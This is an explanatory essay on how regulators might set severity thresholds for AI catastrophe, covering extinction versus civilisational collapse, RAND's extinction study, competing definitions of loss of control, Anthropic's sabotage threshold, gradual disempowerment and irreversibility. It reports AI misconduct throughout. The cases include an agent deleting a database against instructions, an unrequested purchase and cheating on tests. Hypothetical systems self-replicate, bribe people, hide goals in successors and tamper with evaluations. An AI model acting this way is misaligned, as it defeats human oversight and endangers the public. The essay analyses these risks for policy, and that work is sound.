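The usual reply is that the risk won't stay constant. Ord and others think humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will fall. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later century, removing this century's risk is worth 2,000 centuries, compared with one if the risk stays constant. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good enough reasons to expect such a large and lasting fall. The 2,000 figure depends almost entirely on the 0.01% estimate, and there is hardly any evidence about extinction risk thousands of years from now.

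### Would anyone survive a collapse?

Very few people have studied what would happen after a collapse. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* says that governments have little incentive to plan for a world in which their own country has probably disappeared. Rodriguez did one of the most detailed studies, which the Forethought Foundation funded.

She counts civilisation as collapsed if nearly all of the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, water, power, telecommunications and government, stop working at the same time for more than six months. She then asks whether humanity would die out within about a generation as a fairly direct result.

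| Share killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction, if civilisation collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | No major damage to infrastructure or climate | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage and severe climate change | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage and temporary climate change | "Fairly unlikely" |

In the first case, she doubts that civilisation would collapse at all. Most of the experts she spoke to thought systems might fail temporarily in some regions but not everywhere, although a few disagreed. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors (a death rate of 99.999% to 99.9999%), even without damage to the climate or infrastructure.

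She argues partly that survivors would have time to learn. After a disaster that killed half the world's people, stored food and other goods might keep a smaller group of survivors alive for one to ten years. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and she expects at least a tenth of those who survived to be able to carry on doing so. She also cites cases that point the other way. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died because they didn't know how to hunt in parts of the Arctic where the Inuit lived successfully.

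The rest of her argument is about numbers. Suppose *N* survivors live in separate groups of *g* people, and each group dies out with probability *p*. If what happens to one group has no effect on the others, the chance that all of them die out is

p<sup>N/g</sup>

If eight million survivors live in groups of 10,000, there are 800 groups. Even if each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is only about one in 3,000. With groups of 100,000, the chance rises to 45%, but that requires assuming that even groups this large would almost always die out.

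Rodriguez warns that the calculation underestimates the risk if the groups' fates are linked. If there is also a 5% chance that something kills every group at once, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are. A volcanic winter or an ordinary war would rarely leave a hazard this uniform, since some regions are always less affected than others. A hostile AI system that was still operating could be such a hazard, because it could look for the remaining groups and attack them all. Her reassuring results therefore apply better to a disaster that people cause with AI's help than to one in which an AI system is trying to kill everyone.

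She describes her work as a first step. For example, she spent five to ten hours on the section about surviving without food, water and power systems. Her estimates leave out a second catastrophe, centuries of stagnation and permanent dystopia, so they are a poor guide to whether the survivors would ever rebuild.

### Would they rebuild?

William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) is optimistic about recovery. If 99% of people died, the remaining 80 million would be about as many as lived in 2500 BC, but they would have libraries, tools and machines they could take apart and copy. Some would be engineers, chemists and farmers. MacAskill also cites past recoveries. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's population, which took about two centuries to return to its earlier level. The atomic bomb damaged or destroyed about 90% of Hiroshima's buildings, but the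 city's population recovered within a decade.

These cases are weaker evidence than they look. Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, but there would be no outside help after a worldwide collapse. No known disaster has killed more than about a fifth of humanity. Recovery can also be very slow. Rome did not regain its ancient peak population until the 1930s.

MacAskill worries mainly about coal, because the first industrial societies depended on coal near the surface and people have already burned much of it. Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, extends this worry to resources in general. Each civilisation uses up whatever is easiest to reach, so the next one starts with less, and Arepo argues that this might dramatically lower the chance of a flourishing future. But Arepo doesn't count a civilisation as flourishing if it never leaves Earth. Arepo would therefore consider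 a society with the technology of 1900 and no prospect of space travel a failure, though most people would call it a recovery.

In a chapter on collapse and recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, Haydn Belfield considers extinction and permanent collapse unlikely but impossible to rule out. He thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world. If those systems were much worse than today's, people might rebuild industry and still lose much of what made the future valuable.

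### Doubts about recovery bring the two bars together

The comparison between Parfit's two wars can be put into numbers. Count the value of everyone alive today as 1, and suppose each future century is worth the same. Let *F* be the expected number of future centuries and *q* the chance that survivors of the 99% war never recover. If they do recover, assume that the future is as good as it would have been. The 99% war then costs 0.99 + *q*F, and extinction costs 1 + *F*. This table shows how many times worse extinction is:

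| Expected future | Survivors certain to recover | 1 in 10 chance they never recover | 1 in 2 chance they never recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future lives don't count (F = 0) | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 4 centuries (20% risk per century) | 5.1 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 99 centuries (1% risk) | 101 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 9,999 centuries (0.01% risk) | 10,101 | 10 | 2.0 |

Parfit's view is at the bottom left. If recovery is certain and the future is long, extinction is thousands of times worse than a war that kills 99% of people. But if *q*, the chance that survivors never recover, is one in ten, extinction is only about ten times worse, and making the future even longer doesn't raise that figure. In general, extinction is at most about 1/*q* times as bad as the collapse, because the collapse already carries a chance *q* of losing the same future.

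Someone who cares a great deal about future generations and is pessimistic about recovery should treat the collapse and extinction bars almost alike. Someone who cares only about people alive now should too, but for a different reason. A wide gap between the bars makes sense only for people who value the future highly and expect survivors to rebuild.

The probability of each outcome matters too. If a system is 100 times more likely to cause a collapse than to kill everyone directly, and one collapse in 100 is permanent, then permanent collapse is as likely as direct extinction. A rule that covered only direct extinction would leave out half the risk of losing humanity's future.

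### What capabilities would each outcome need?

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad routes to catastrophe that worry experts: people using very powerful AI as a weapon, and people losing control of it. To cause 10 million deaths, a system may only have to help someone who intends harm. Righetti's virology coach could help cause that many deaths, at the top of the estimated range.

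A collapse requires damage that reaches almost every region and outlasts people's ability to repair it. A system could contribute by making a much deadlier pathogen available, or by giving false information to a government that is deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. The system wouldn't need a hostile goal or the ability to function after the collapse. A more autonomous system might attack infrastructure directly. RAND built a 2025 exercise around an AI system that controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies.

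RAND also published the most detailed study of extinction, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained in Scientific American that the team started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample. They asked whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try, and didn't count a collapse with survivors.

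They examined three methods. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusions on each:

| Method | Could it cause extinction? | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The team found no plausible way | Too few warheads to target everyone or contaminate all farmland, and too little ash compared with the impact that killed the dinosaurs |
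| Pathogens | The team couldn't rule it out | Reaching isolated communities, and continuing to operate as the people who maintain the AI system die |
| Geoengineering | Yes, by heating the planet until nowhere is habitable | Hiding industrial production of extremely potent greenhouse gases on a huge scale |

Ordinary climate change would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. The RAND team called the geoengineering result a "potential falsification" of their hypothesis, but also found it unclear what AI would contribute. If people could do the same thing without AI, the result is a reason to monitor the chemicals involved, but it does little to show which AI systems are dangerous.

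The team concluded that none of the three methods could cause extinction by accident. Someone would have to intend it, and an AI system acting for itself would need all the capabilities listed earlier, such as deceiving people and operating without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks developers could plausibly create such a system, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the worst greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research.

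The study gives better evidence about how hard extinction would be than about how likely it is. Finding a way to cause extinction would have shown that it is possible, but three people's failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists, especially if an attacker might be cleverer than they are. They also considered the methods mostly one at a time. According to the passages in The Sociable, the report acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine them, for example by using nuclear weapons against communities that had escaped a pathogen. It adds that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

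The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) makes the more basic objection that people who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died and a country of nine million surrendered. The same ratio of deaths to population would mean about a million deaths worldwide. An AI system that took control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any pace.

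The Dutch case doesn't support a ratio that precise. A large German army had already invaded, and that army and the threat of more bombing together made resistance look hopeless. The surrender also wasn't permanent, since other countries were still fighting and freed the Netherlands five years later. But the objection doesn't depend on the ratio. If taking control is easier than killing everyone, a study of direct killing overestimates the capability a system would need.

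The team thought that data centres and power stations would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died, but robots could weaken this obstacle too. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND raised the possibility that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from giving a hostile AI system a physical presence. Software alone wouldn't let robots mine fuel or make computer chips, but the size of the obstacle depends on how the economy develops as well as on the model.

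### How far does the limit move?

In the earlier model, with an α of 1 and a tolerance fixed at one in 1,000 per year, raising the bar from 50 deaths to 10 million would remove the limit. Even a system certain to kill 50 people every year would have a one-in-200,000 chance of killing 10 million, and its chance of killing everyone would be lower still.

The margin is smaller for real pathways. When the regulator in the first example raised the bar to 10 million deaths, the virology coach was under the limit by only about a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings.

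The model can't usefully compare collapse with extinction, because it measures severity only by the number of deaths. It puts a bar at 99% of humanity and a bar at 100% about a hundredth of a doubling apart. RAND's work suggests that the last 1% would be far harder to kill than this small gap implies. If only one in 1,000 catastrophes that killed 99% of people went on to kill the rest, the extinction limit would be ten doublings above the collapse limit, given the same tolerance for both.

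How much of that increase remains depends on how much stricter the tolerance for extinction is. If the regulator sets it by how bad each outcome is, the table above supplies the answer:

| View | Extinction tolerance stricter by | Extinction limit compared with collapse limit |
|---|---|---|
| Only present people count | 1.01 times | 10 doublings higher |
| Long future, 1 in 10 collapses permanent | 10 times | 6.6 doublings higher |
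| Long future, recovery certain | 10,101 times | 3.3 doublings lower |

Anyone who fully accepts Parfit's argument can therefore use an extinction bar and still end up with a lower limit than a regulator who worries about collapse. But the one-in-1,000 figure and the length of the future are both invented. If the last survivors were even harder to kill, the strict tolerance in the bottom row might not cancel the whole increase.

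Forecasts of extinction vary enough to change whether AI counts as dangerous. Scientific American reports that predictions of AI causing extinction by 2100 often fall between zero and 10%. Ten per cent over 75 years is about one in 700 per year. A regulator who believed that figure would find that AI as a whole exceeds an annual tolerance of one in 1,000, even if only extinction counted as a catastrophe. Vermeer and his colleagues doubt that such forecasts are useful for policy.

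A strict tolerance is also hard to apply. If the regulator tightened its tolerance of one in 1,000 per year for 50 deaths in proportion to the number of deaths, the tolerance for killing eight billion people would be about one in 160 billion per year, before counting any future lives. In a 2010 paper on the risks of particle colliders, Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that when a calculated probability is this small, the chance of a mistake in the calculation is far larger. A company that calculated a risk of one in a trillion would have shown very little unless the chance of a mistake in its calculation was also tiny.

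A regulator could instead ask for evidence that a system lacks at least one of the capabilities that RAND considers necessary. The easiest to rule out is probably operating without human maintainers, since data centres depend on people for power and repairs. That would put the limit for extinction very high. But a system that had already taken control could make people maintain it until robots could replace them. If the regulator takes that possibility seriously, developers would have to show instead that the system cannot take control.

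## When does loss of human control count as the catastrophe?

A developer who has to show that a system cannot take control needs to know what losing control means, but official definitions differ. Under the broadest definition, people lost control of an AI system when a coding agent ignored its instructions and deleted a company's database. Narrower definitions apply only when regaining control is extremely expensive or impossible.

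The House of Lords Library notes that the effects of losing control of an AI system would depend on the system's powers and objectives. A chatbot that nobody could switch off might only be a nuisance, but a system connected to weapons could kill millions. California's law sets its threshold at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, and treats loss of control as one possible cause. The alternative is to count the loss of control itself as the catastrophe. The main reason to do so is that people who cannot regain control cannot prevent whatever comes next, so a rule that applies only after people have died may come too late. The main difficulty with this approach is deciding when control has been lost.

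### Two official definitions

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition doesn't require the loss to be permanent. Elsewhere, the Code lists being difficult or impossible to reverse as one of six features that contribute to a systemic risk, none of which is essential.

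Read literally, this covers things that have already happened. Examples from Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, include the deleted database and a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made without asking, when the user had only told it to find the cheapest option. Even a model that cheats on a test might qualify, since the user couldn't reliably direct it to do the task.

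Stix and colleagues think the Code's drafters meant something more severe than a deleted database, for two reasons. The scenarios they found in the literature on loss of control all involve far more damage, and the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market. The second reason is much stronger, because researchers rarely write scenarios about small mishaps, even if they think the term covers them. But a deleted database could still be evidence of a systemic risk, even if it is too small to be one itself.

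The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report defined loss of control more narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The database incident doesn't meet this definition because people regained control easily. Stix and colleagues pointed out that the wording doesn't settle whether the definition covers cases where people could regain control, but only with great difficulty and at great cost.

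In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues changed the condition: regaining control must now be "either extremely costly or impossible". If engineers knew they could remove a rogue system by shutting down a country's data centres for a month, they would have a clear path to regaining control, so the old definition would arguably exclude this case, but the new one includes it. The new edition gives no threshold for "extremely costly". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses "no clear path".

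The definition of loss of control affects whether there is a capability limit at all, as well as how high it is. If the definition includes any failure to follow instructions, a weak model that misunderstands its user may qualify more often than a strong one. There is then no level of capability above which systems become dangerous, and the remedy might be a better model. Under the 2026 definition, loss of control requires a system with advanced abilities, such as evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and stopping people from taking countermeasures. Bengio and colleagues add that the system must also tend to use these abilities against human control and be deployed where it has the opportunity to do so. A capability test alone therefore can't establish that a model is over the limit.

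Other definitions are closer to the EU's. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Prediction is a demanding test, since the programmers of a strong chess engine can't predict its moves but can easily switch it off. The definition in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill includes a system that pursues goals different from its operators'. Other industries also use the term for events that people can recover from. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in road safety that a car has turned away from where the driver was steering. A broad definition makes sense for engineers, who want to know about such events because some end in crashes, but it is a poor definition of a catastrophe.

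### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues wanted a definition that policymakers could use, so they reviewed 130 works to see what researchers describe as loss of control. They kept the works that described in detail how an AI system could cause some outcome. A scenario counted as loss of control if it met any of four definitions: those of the EU, Hawley and Blumenthal, the 2025 Safety Report and the original Singapore Consensus. That left 40 scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough for the team to estimate an economic cost.

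They placed the 12 on a graph with two axes. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping both the AI system and any process it has set off. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes while it is falling, as opposed to standing the fallen ones back up. The graph has three regions:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
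- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can do it, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in losses. They adjusted for inflation a figure from a 2011 American government assessment of national risks, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of $1 billion or more. The same assessment used a threshold of $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Using that threshold instead would have put the line about ten times lower.

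The top of the scale, about $550 trillion, represents extinction and is roughly the average of two estimates. The first is the world's total wealth, about $487 trillion. The second, $600 trillion, comes from a 2004 calculation by the American judge Richard Posner that values a life at $50,000. At the US Department of Transportation's much higher value per life, the deaths of all Americans would cost eight times Apollo's figure for all of humanity.

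Costs this far apart don't fit on an ordinary axis, so the researchers converted them to scores with a logarithm:

score = 100 × log<sub>10</sub>(cost in dollars) / log<sub>10</sub>(5.5 × 10<sup>14</sup>)

A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. Each tenfold increase adds about 6.8 points. Some of Apollo's scenarios are shown here with severity bars from earlier sections:

| Harm | Cost | Score |
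|---|---|---|
| Bar for property damage in California and New York | $1 billion | 61 |
| Apollo's line between deviation and bounded loss of control | $1.4 billion | 62 |
| An AI system copies itself to other computers and steals billions | $3 billion | 64 |
| An AI email assistant gradually makes Americans more anxious | $6.3 billion a year | 66 |
| Lowest reading of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | $200 billion | 77 |
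| An AI security system locks staff out of American infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| AI-run companies cause harm, and shutting them down causes decades of economic disruption | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| Human extinction | About $550 trillion | 100 |

California's threshold for a catastrophe is just below Apollo's threshold for loss of control. If a model evaded its developer's control and destroyed $1.2 billion of property in one incident, California would classify the incident as a catastrophe, but Apollo would classify it as a deviation rather than loss of control. OpenAI's threshold is higher, well within Apollo's category of bounded loss of control.

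Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, and the other four end in extinction. Stix and colleagues infer that most researchers have bounded loss of control in mind. Twelve is a small number for that conclusion, and the filter favored some outcomes over others. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction is unusually easy to put a cost on. Vaguer outcomes were more likely to drop out, and they left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain. One of the four extinction scenarios was originally about permanent disempowerment, but it stayed in because its author thought extinction was the most likely form.

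### One figure for both axes

Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so every scenario has the same score on both axes of the graph. They explain that the scenarios rarely include enough detail about persistence to estimate its cost separately, and that harms which take longer to stop usually cost more, as with blackouts and recessions. They consider the two figures roughly equivalent for the scenarios they plotted.

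The $3 billion theft shows why this is doubtful. In that scenario, the AI system has illicit copies of itself on other computers, bribes people to approve its code, and empties the bank accounts of anyone who tries to stop it. It would be extremely hard to stop, but its persistence score is only 64, because the estimate includes only the stolen money. (A note on the method puts the cheapest scenario at $30 billion, which doesn't match this estimate or the one for the email assistant.)

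Uuk and colleagues summarise bounded loss of control as high in severity but low in persistence, and strict loss of control as high in both. This distinction would be useful, but the graph can't show it. The graph also can't show an event with low severity and high persistence, such as a system that nobody can shut down but that has so far done no harm. This kind of case worries people who want to count loss of control as a catastrophe in its own right.

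A regulator could still use Apollo's lower threshold as a dollar threshold for severity, but in practice it would work much like California's $1 billion threshold and add little information about whether people could regain control. To measure persistence separately, researchers would need another unit, such as how long it would take to stop the system or how many data centres would have to be shut down to stop it.

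### Sabotage that changes the odds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead sets a threshold for sabotage. To reach it, people must rely heavily on the system, and the system must have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals by itself and hide what it is doing. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the chance of a later global catastrophe.

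Anthropic expects this to apply first to AI systems that do a lot of work inside major AI companies. Such a system might alter its successor's training to give it a hidden goal, and might also tamper with the tests meant to find that goal. This would count as harm because it makes a later catastrophe more likely, even though it would hurt nobody at the time and might never hurt anyone.

Counting loss of control as the catastrophe can lower the capability limit. Suppose a system has a 1% chance per year of carrying out sabotage that raises the odds of a global catastrophe by five percentage points. The system then adds 1% of 5%, or one in 2,000, to the yearly risk of catastrophe. A regulator who counts only the catastrophe and accepts a yearly chance of one in 1,000 would allow the system. If the regulator counts the sabotage itself and keeps the same tolerance, the system's risk is ten times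 the limit. The highest acceptable chance of sabotage has fallen from 2% to 0.1%, a factor of 20. The regulator could offset this by accepting a chance of sabotage 20 times as high as the chance of catastrophe it accepts, but only if somebody can estimate how much the sabotage changes the odds of catastrophe.

Anthropic gives no figure for "substantially" and no tolerance. It asks only whether the sabotage is plausible, which is a lower standard of proof than whether it is likely. The test also covers what the system could do if somebody or something directed it towards sabotage, so evaluators don't have to show that it has any tendency to sabotage. This makes the limit stricter than one based on the Safety Report's three conditions.

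The threshold also depends on how people use the system. The same model could be over it when writing most of an AI company's code and under it when answering questions for a small shop. Restricting access can therefore widen the range in which a company's model is both useful and safe, without making the model less capable. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first, the argument might rely mainly on the systems' limited abilities. As those abilities grow, developers would probably need to add code review, monitoring and evidence that the systems don't tend to deceive people.

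Anthropic says that irreversible sabotage "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage. If staff find out that a system has tampered with its successor, they can delete the successor and train another. Defining the threshold this way makes it easier to test, because evaluators can check whether a system could get sabotage past the company's reviewers. But some sabotage could be obvious and still irreversible, for example if a system published its own weights and thousands of people downloaded them.

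A larger problem is that nobody knows the odds of a global catastrophe, so nobody can check whether an act has raised them by 0.1 percentage points or by 10. People may not even notice successful sabotage of this kind, whereas they can count the casualties of an attack. Anthropic's threshold is therefore more useful for choosing precautions than for judging afterwards whether a catastrophe has occurred.

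### Loss of control without an event

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control gradually, without any attack, escape or act of sabotage. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people. Companies needed workers and customers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas needed people to spread them.

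If AI systems do these things more cheaply, that dependence weakens. A company that replaces its staff with AI no longer has to worry about strikes. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, as sometimes happens in countries that depend on oil revenue. These changes can reinforce each other, since rich companies can influence both laws and public opinion. People may end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

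A severity threshold for single events can't detect a gradual loss of human control. Suppose each new generation of models moves 2% of the decisions still in human hands to AI systems that nobody effectively reviews. After 50 generations, people would make about 36% of the decisions they made at the start. No generation would have moved more decisions than the first, so a rule that judged each generation separately and approved the first would have approved them all. A regulator would need to measure how much control people have left and set a limit on the total loss. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring disempowerment, but there is no accepted unit for it.

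In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption slowly weaken society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived.

Kasirzadeh's account implies that a model becomes more dangerous as society weakens, even if its capabilities stay the same, because the same cyberattack does more damage. A capability limit that was right in one year could therefore be too high ten years later, even with the same severity bar and tolerance. The account also gives regulators a reason to care about harms far below the bar, because these help determine how bad the next disaster will be.

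Critics of the gradual account doubt that people would let it happen. If AI systems are loyal and well informed, people can ask them whether humans are losing influence, and vote or organise to stop it while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make this difficult, since a company or country that keeps humans in charge may fall behind one that doesn't. This argument is weaker if rivals can coordinate well. Countries have agreed on some limits to competition, as with chemical weapons, but giving up a large part of economic growth would be a much bigger sacrifice.

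Another objection is that people never had this kind of control, so they don't have much to lose. Nobody directs the world economy, and most people have little influence over their government. But losing that little influence would still matter, because a government that can ignore its whole population is different from one that often ignores individuals.

Official definitions treat gradual loss of control inconsistently. Bengio and colleagues call it *passive* loss of control and leave it out of their main discussion, which covers systems that actively undermine control. The Singapore Consensus includes both kinds. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* classes gradual disempowerment as accidental and recommends circuit-breakers for accidents, such as automatic shutdowns modelled on trading halts in stock markets. Circuit-breakers seem a poor fit for gradual loss, because only a sudden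 change sets them off. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) expects loss of control to emerge gradually more often than all at once. If that is right, definitions that exclude gradual loss leave out the more likely kind.

### Control over what?

Most of these definitions are about control over AI systems. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that people should care more about control over their own lives. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so will still be hungry.

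They think control has four requirements and can fail at any of them. In a hospital that uses AI to assign beds, for example, the managers must be able to set goals and change them. They must also be able to see what is happening, decide what to do and act on the decision. They need enough capacity to deal with disturbances, such as spare staff for an epidemic. And the goals of the hospital's different parts must be compatible, so that the bed-assignment system doesn't fill wards that the surgeons need empty.

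On this account, people can lose control without an AI system gaining it. For example, the hospital loses control if the bed system breaks down and nobody remembers how to assign beds by hand. People could also keep control of what matters to them without controlling every AI system, if they had other ways to get food, medicine and so on.

Control also depends on whose goals are considered and how broad those goals are. A company might be fully in control of a chatbot while some of its users have lost control of their spending. A hospital might lose control of its beds for a day and still treat all its patients. A severity bar could therefore be defined by a goal people can no longer achieve instead of a number of deaths. "A hospital can no longer assign beds" would be a very low bar, and "humanity can no longer reliably feed itself" would be a very high one.

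The account covers gradual loss better than the others, but it is too broad to be a danger threshold by itself. Chin and colleagues accept that AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose some control, and that such losses have been possible for a long time. A flood or a bank failure could also qualify. Regulators would still have to decide which goals matter enough, and that is another choice of severity bar. A plain reading of four of the definitions gives these results:

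| Case | EU Code, read literally | 2026 Safety Report | Apollo | Chin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a company's database against instructions | Yes | No | Deviation | Yes, for the company |
| Copies of a model run on servers that nobody can find, and have done no harm | Yes | Yes, if regaining control would be extremely costly | Deviation, because the cost so far is tiny | Yes, for anyone trying to shut them down |
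| An AI system locks staff out of hospitals and ports, at a cost of trillions | Yes | Yes | Bounded | Yes, for the country |
| Over decades, people become unable to manage without obedient AI systems | Probably not, since each model follows instructions | Not in its main discussion | Outside the study | Yes, if people can no longer set or achieve their own goals |

The hidden copies are the hardest case for a regulator. Under Apollo's lower threshold, they would not count as a catastrophe until they had done $1.4 billion of damage, and by then there might be many more of them. Anthropic's approach would allow an earlier response if the copies had substantially and irreversibly raised the odds of a later disaster, but the regulator would have to judge that with no victims and very little evidence. If the copies turned out to be harmless, an emergency shutdown of the data centres that might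 be hosting them could do more damage than the copies would have.

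## How do reversibility and recovery shift the limit?

If engineers could find and delete the hidden copies in an afternoon, a regulator could wait to see whether the copies did any harm, but if nobody could ever delete them, the regulator would have to decide before much evidence came in. It makes sense to accept much less risk from copies that nobody can remove, even if they are no more capable.

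People who call a harm irreversible may mean that nobody can stop the process causing it, or that nobody can restore things to how they were. Both senses concern *reversibility*, whereas *recoverability* is whether survivors can eventually regain what they lost, even if the harm itself can't be undone. A nuclear war might end within a day and still leave damage that nobody could reverse, though Rodriguez and MacAskill were fairly hopeful that survivors would recover.

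### Four layers of recovery

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, divide recovery into four layers, which officials would assess when they decide whether an incident needs an international response:

- **Containment.** Can anyone halt the process that is doing the harm? Officials can usually tell within hours.
- **Control restoration.** Can the people responsible for the system direct, modify or shut it down again? This may take days or weeks to establish.
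- **Technical restoration.** Can engineers recover the earlier technical state, such as clean training data and undamaged model weights? This may take weeks or months.
- **Societal restoration.** Can institutions, markets and public trust return to their earlier state? Nobody may know for years.

For each layer, officials would estimate *D*, the share of the change that people can't undo, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible). Since nobody knows *D* in the first hours, officials would start with the highest value that fits the early reports and revise it later.

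When full restoration is possible but far too expensive, people can agree on a *target state*, as they do with polluted land, where the site of a future factory needn't be as clean as a meadow. *D* is then the damage that remains at the target. Setting *D* is therefore partly a political judgement, and Gomez and colleagues accept that a rich country may consider a repair feasible when a poorer one wouldn't.

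They also criticise existing laws for treating irreversibility as a feature of certain kinds of harm. The EU's AI Act mentions it for critical infrastructure, and California's SB 53 doesn't mention it at all. Under SB 53, $900 million of property damage falls below the threshold even if the owners can never repair it.

The table applies the four layers to three kinds of incident. The entries are illustrative judgements, not findings by Gomez and colleagues.

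| Layer | Attack on a power grid | Released pathogen | Leaked model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Yes, if operators can isolate the affected equipment | Only while the outbreak is small enough to quarantine | The developer can close the leak but can't recall the copies |
| Control restoration | Yes, once operators have shut the attacker out | Hardly applies, since nobody can direct a virus | No |
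| Technical restoration | Mostly, though large transformers can take over a year to replace | Rarely; smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated | The developer's own copy still works, but the weights will never be secret again |
| Societal restoration | Probably, apart from the deaths | Probably in time, apart from the deaths | Depends on what people do with the copies |

The grid attack is the most reversible of these incidents, yet it might kill hundreds of people in its first week. The leak may harm nobody at first, but Gomez and colleagues would still immediately escalate the theft of a dangerous model's weights, because the thief can pass the capability on to others.

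Their rule that each layer is a precondition for the next seems too strict. If people permanently lose control of a system, *D* is 1 for technical and societal restoration by definition. But societies have recovered from many epidemics without controlling the virus, thanks to immunity and vaccines. Similarly, a leaked model might do little lasting damage if software companies fixed the flaws it could exploit. The rule fits better when an AI system actively resists repairs.

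### Option value

An irreversible harm lasts longer than a reversible one, so it usually does more damage. Economists have identified another reason to be careful, which is that people might learn more later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies decisions about developing natural areas. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) recounts its example of a redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to logging.

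Suppose the authorities don't yet know how valuable the forest is. If they preserve it, they can still log it later if it turns out to be worth little, but once they log it, they can't get it back even if it turns out to be worth a great deal. Preserving the forest therefore has extra value, because it lets them use information that arrives later. The French economist Claude Henry made a similar argument in the same year.

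Economists call this extra value *quasi-option value*. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain and people can learn something by waiting. Even a regulator who cares only about average outcomes should take it into account, because it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

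### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has an AI system it could use for 20 years. The system has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case it produces benefits worth 10 a year (in billions of dollars, say), and a 10% chance of being harmful, in which case it costs society *L* a year. If the company waits a year, it will learn from tests which kind of system it has, and it will deploy only a safe one. If it deploys now, it will find out by the end of the first year.

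Waiting gives up one year of benefits and avoids all the harm, so its expected value is

0.9 × 10 × 19 = 171

If the company deploys now and can stop any harm after a year, the expected value is

0.9 × 10 × 20 − 0.1 × L = 180 − 0.1L

This is better than waiting when L is below 90. If the company can't stop the harm, society pays L for all 20 years, and the expected value of deploying now is

0.9 × 10 × 20 − 0.1 × L × 20 = 180 − 2L

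This is better than waiting only when L is below 4.5.

A regulator who overlooked the option to wait would compare deploying the unstoppable system with never deploying it, and approve it whenever L was below 90. At an L of 10, for example, deploying now is worth 160, but waiting is worth 171. The difference of 11 is the quasi-option value.

Most real harms lie between these extremes, and each kind of irreversibility lowers the limit on L:

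| If the system is harmful | Deploying now beats waiting when L is below |
|---|---|
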